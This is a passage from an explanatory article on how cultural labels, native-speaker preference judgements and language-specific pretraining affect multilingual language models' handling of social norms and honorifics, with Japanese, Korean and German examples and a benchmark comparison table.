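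Simply selecting cultural examples didn't help much. Sahu and colleagues tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 475,000 of them, most translated from English. Its score on NormAd, a test of social norms, rose from 70.8% to 71.0%, while its mathematics score fell by 5 points.

A second experiment kept all the data and added labels for culture, place, subject, task and language. This raised a fine-tuned base model's NormAd score from 65.4% to 73.4%, without any native text. The base model may have already learned a good deal about social norms, and the labels may have helped it apply what it had learned. GPT-4.5 likewise switched to Japanese family names when its prompt mentioned a Japanese supervisor. But the labels covered much more than culture, so it's unclear which of them helped, and NormAd doesn't test how politely a model writes.

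### Judgements from native speakers

A translated preference pair still reflects a choice between two English answers. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) avoided this by asking native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese to judge answers in their own languages. The annotators scored replies from nine models on a scale of 1 to 10 for how well they fitted local expectations. The highest- and lowest-rated replies to each question formed a pair for DPO. When other Japanese speakers re-rated a sample, their scores correlated at 0.93 with the first set, so the ratings reflect more than individual taste.

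Tuning on these pairs worked better than tuning on general preference data, including translated pairs, although the general datasets were 3 to 17 times as large. All four models that Guo and colleagues tuned scored higher on questions about Japanese social norms, but only by 0.03 to 0.33 points out of 10. The Chinese gains were larger, from 0.18 to 0.74 points, perhaps because there were twice as many Chinese training questions. Each norms test had only 30 questions, so the Japanese gains could be due to chance.

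This is still the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that native judgements improve pragmatics, but the questions are about norms. Native speakers studying abroad wrote many of them by looking for posts about culture shock. A model trained on such data could learn when a Japanese guest should take off their shoes and still use the wrong verb form when writing to the host. An annotator could mark an answer down for its tone, but a single rating doesn't separate tone from content.

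A more direct dataset could ask German speakers to choose between a *du* and a *Sie* version of the same note, first to a landlord and then to a flatmate. Native speakers' judgements should add the most here, because English comparisons can't show which pronoun fits.

### Models built for one language

Some developers add large amounts of text in one language before post-training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) shows why this can be necessary. In the experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded models for reasoning in Japanese before answering. A model with extra Japanese pretraining reasoned entirely in Japanese within a few hundred steps. A model without it was still reasoning in English after about 15,000 steps, unless a task asked for Japanese output. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows occasionally. German assistants already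 use both *du* and *Sie*, so extra German pretraining probably matters less for choosing between them.

Most comparisons of Japanese models combine several changes. The Swallow team (2026) started from the same base model as Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and added Japanese pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. Its model scored 4.6 points higher than Alibaba's version on knowledge about Japan and 3.8 points higher on difficult reasoning questions. These scores don't show which change helped, or whether the model became more polite.

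TinySwallow, the small Japanese model that Braun tested, did well on honorifics. This would be good evidence that Japanese training helps if models trained mainly on English did worse, but Braun has not yet tested the two planned for comparison, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, compares a model before and after Japanese post-training. Its Namazu model, a further tuned version of the open model Kimi K2.6, did better than Kimi on a test of translation between Japanese and English that takes honorific language into account. The test is the company's own, according to its product page, *japan-vibes LLM*. It also covers Japanese names, so the improvement may have little to do with honorifics. In announcing a translation tool, Sakana AI argues that existing tools lose how formal or familiar a Japanese text sounds. The company wants its own tool to preserve this, which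 is a sensible aim, but it isn't evidence that the tool succeeds.

Korean offers a more informative comparison. KT, a South Korean telecom company, trained Mi:dm 2.0 largely for Korean from the start. Its preference data includes pairs for instructions about honorific tone. KT also used some translated English examples to help skills carry over to Korean. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* reports scores on K-Pragmatics, which covers honorifics, vocabulary and proverbs, and on HAE-RAE, a test of knowledge about Korean society and culture.

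| | K-Pragmatics | HAE-RAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mi:dm 2.0 Base (11.5 billion parameters) | 86.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.7 | 68.4 |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B (also Korean) | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 49.5 |

Mi:dm leads Qwen3 by 13 points on knowledge of Korean culture, but the two tie on pragmatics. The tie is more striking because KT, which develops Mi:dm, also created the K-Pragmatics benchmark, and a developer's own test is more likely to favour its model than a competitor's. Qwen3's developer doesn't focus on Korean, so a general multilingual model can apparently do as well on this kind of test, though Qwen3 is also somewhat larger. But KT reports only one score for the whole benchmark, so Mi:dm could be much better than Qwen3 at honorifics and worse at proverbs without the totals showing it.
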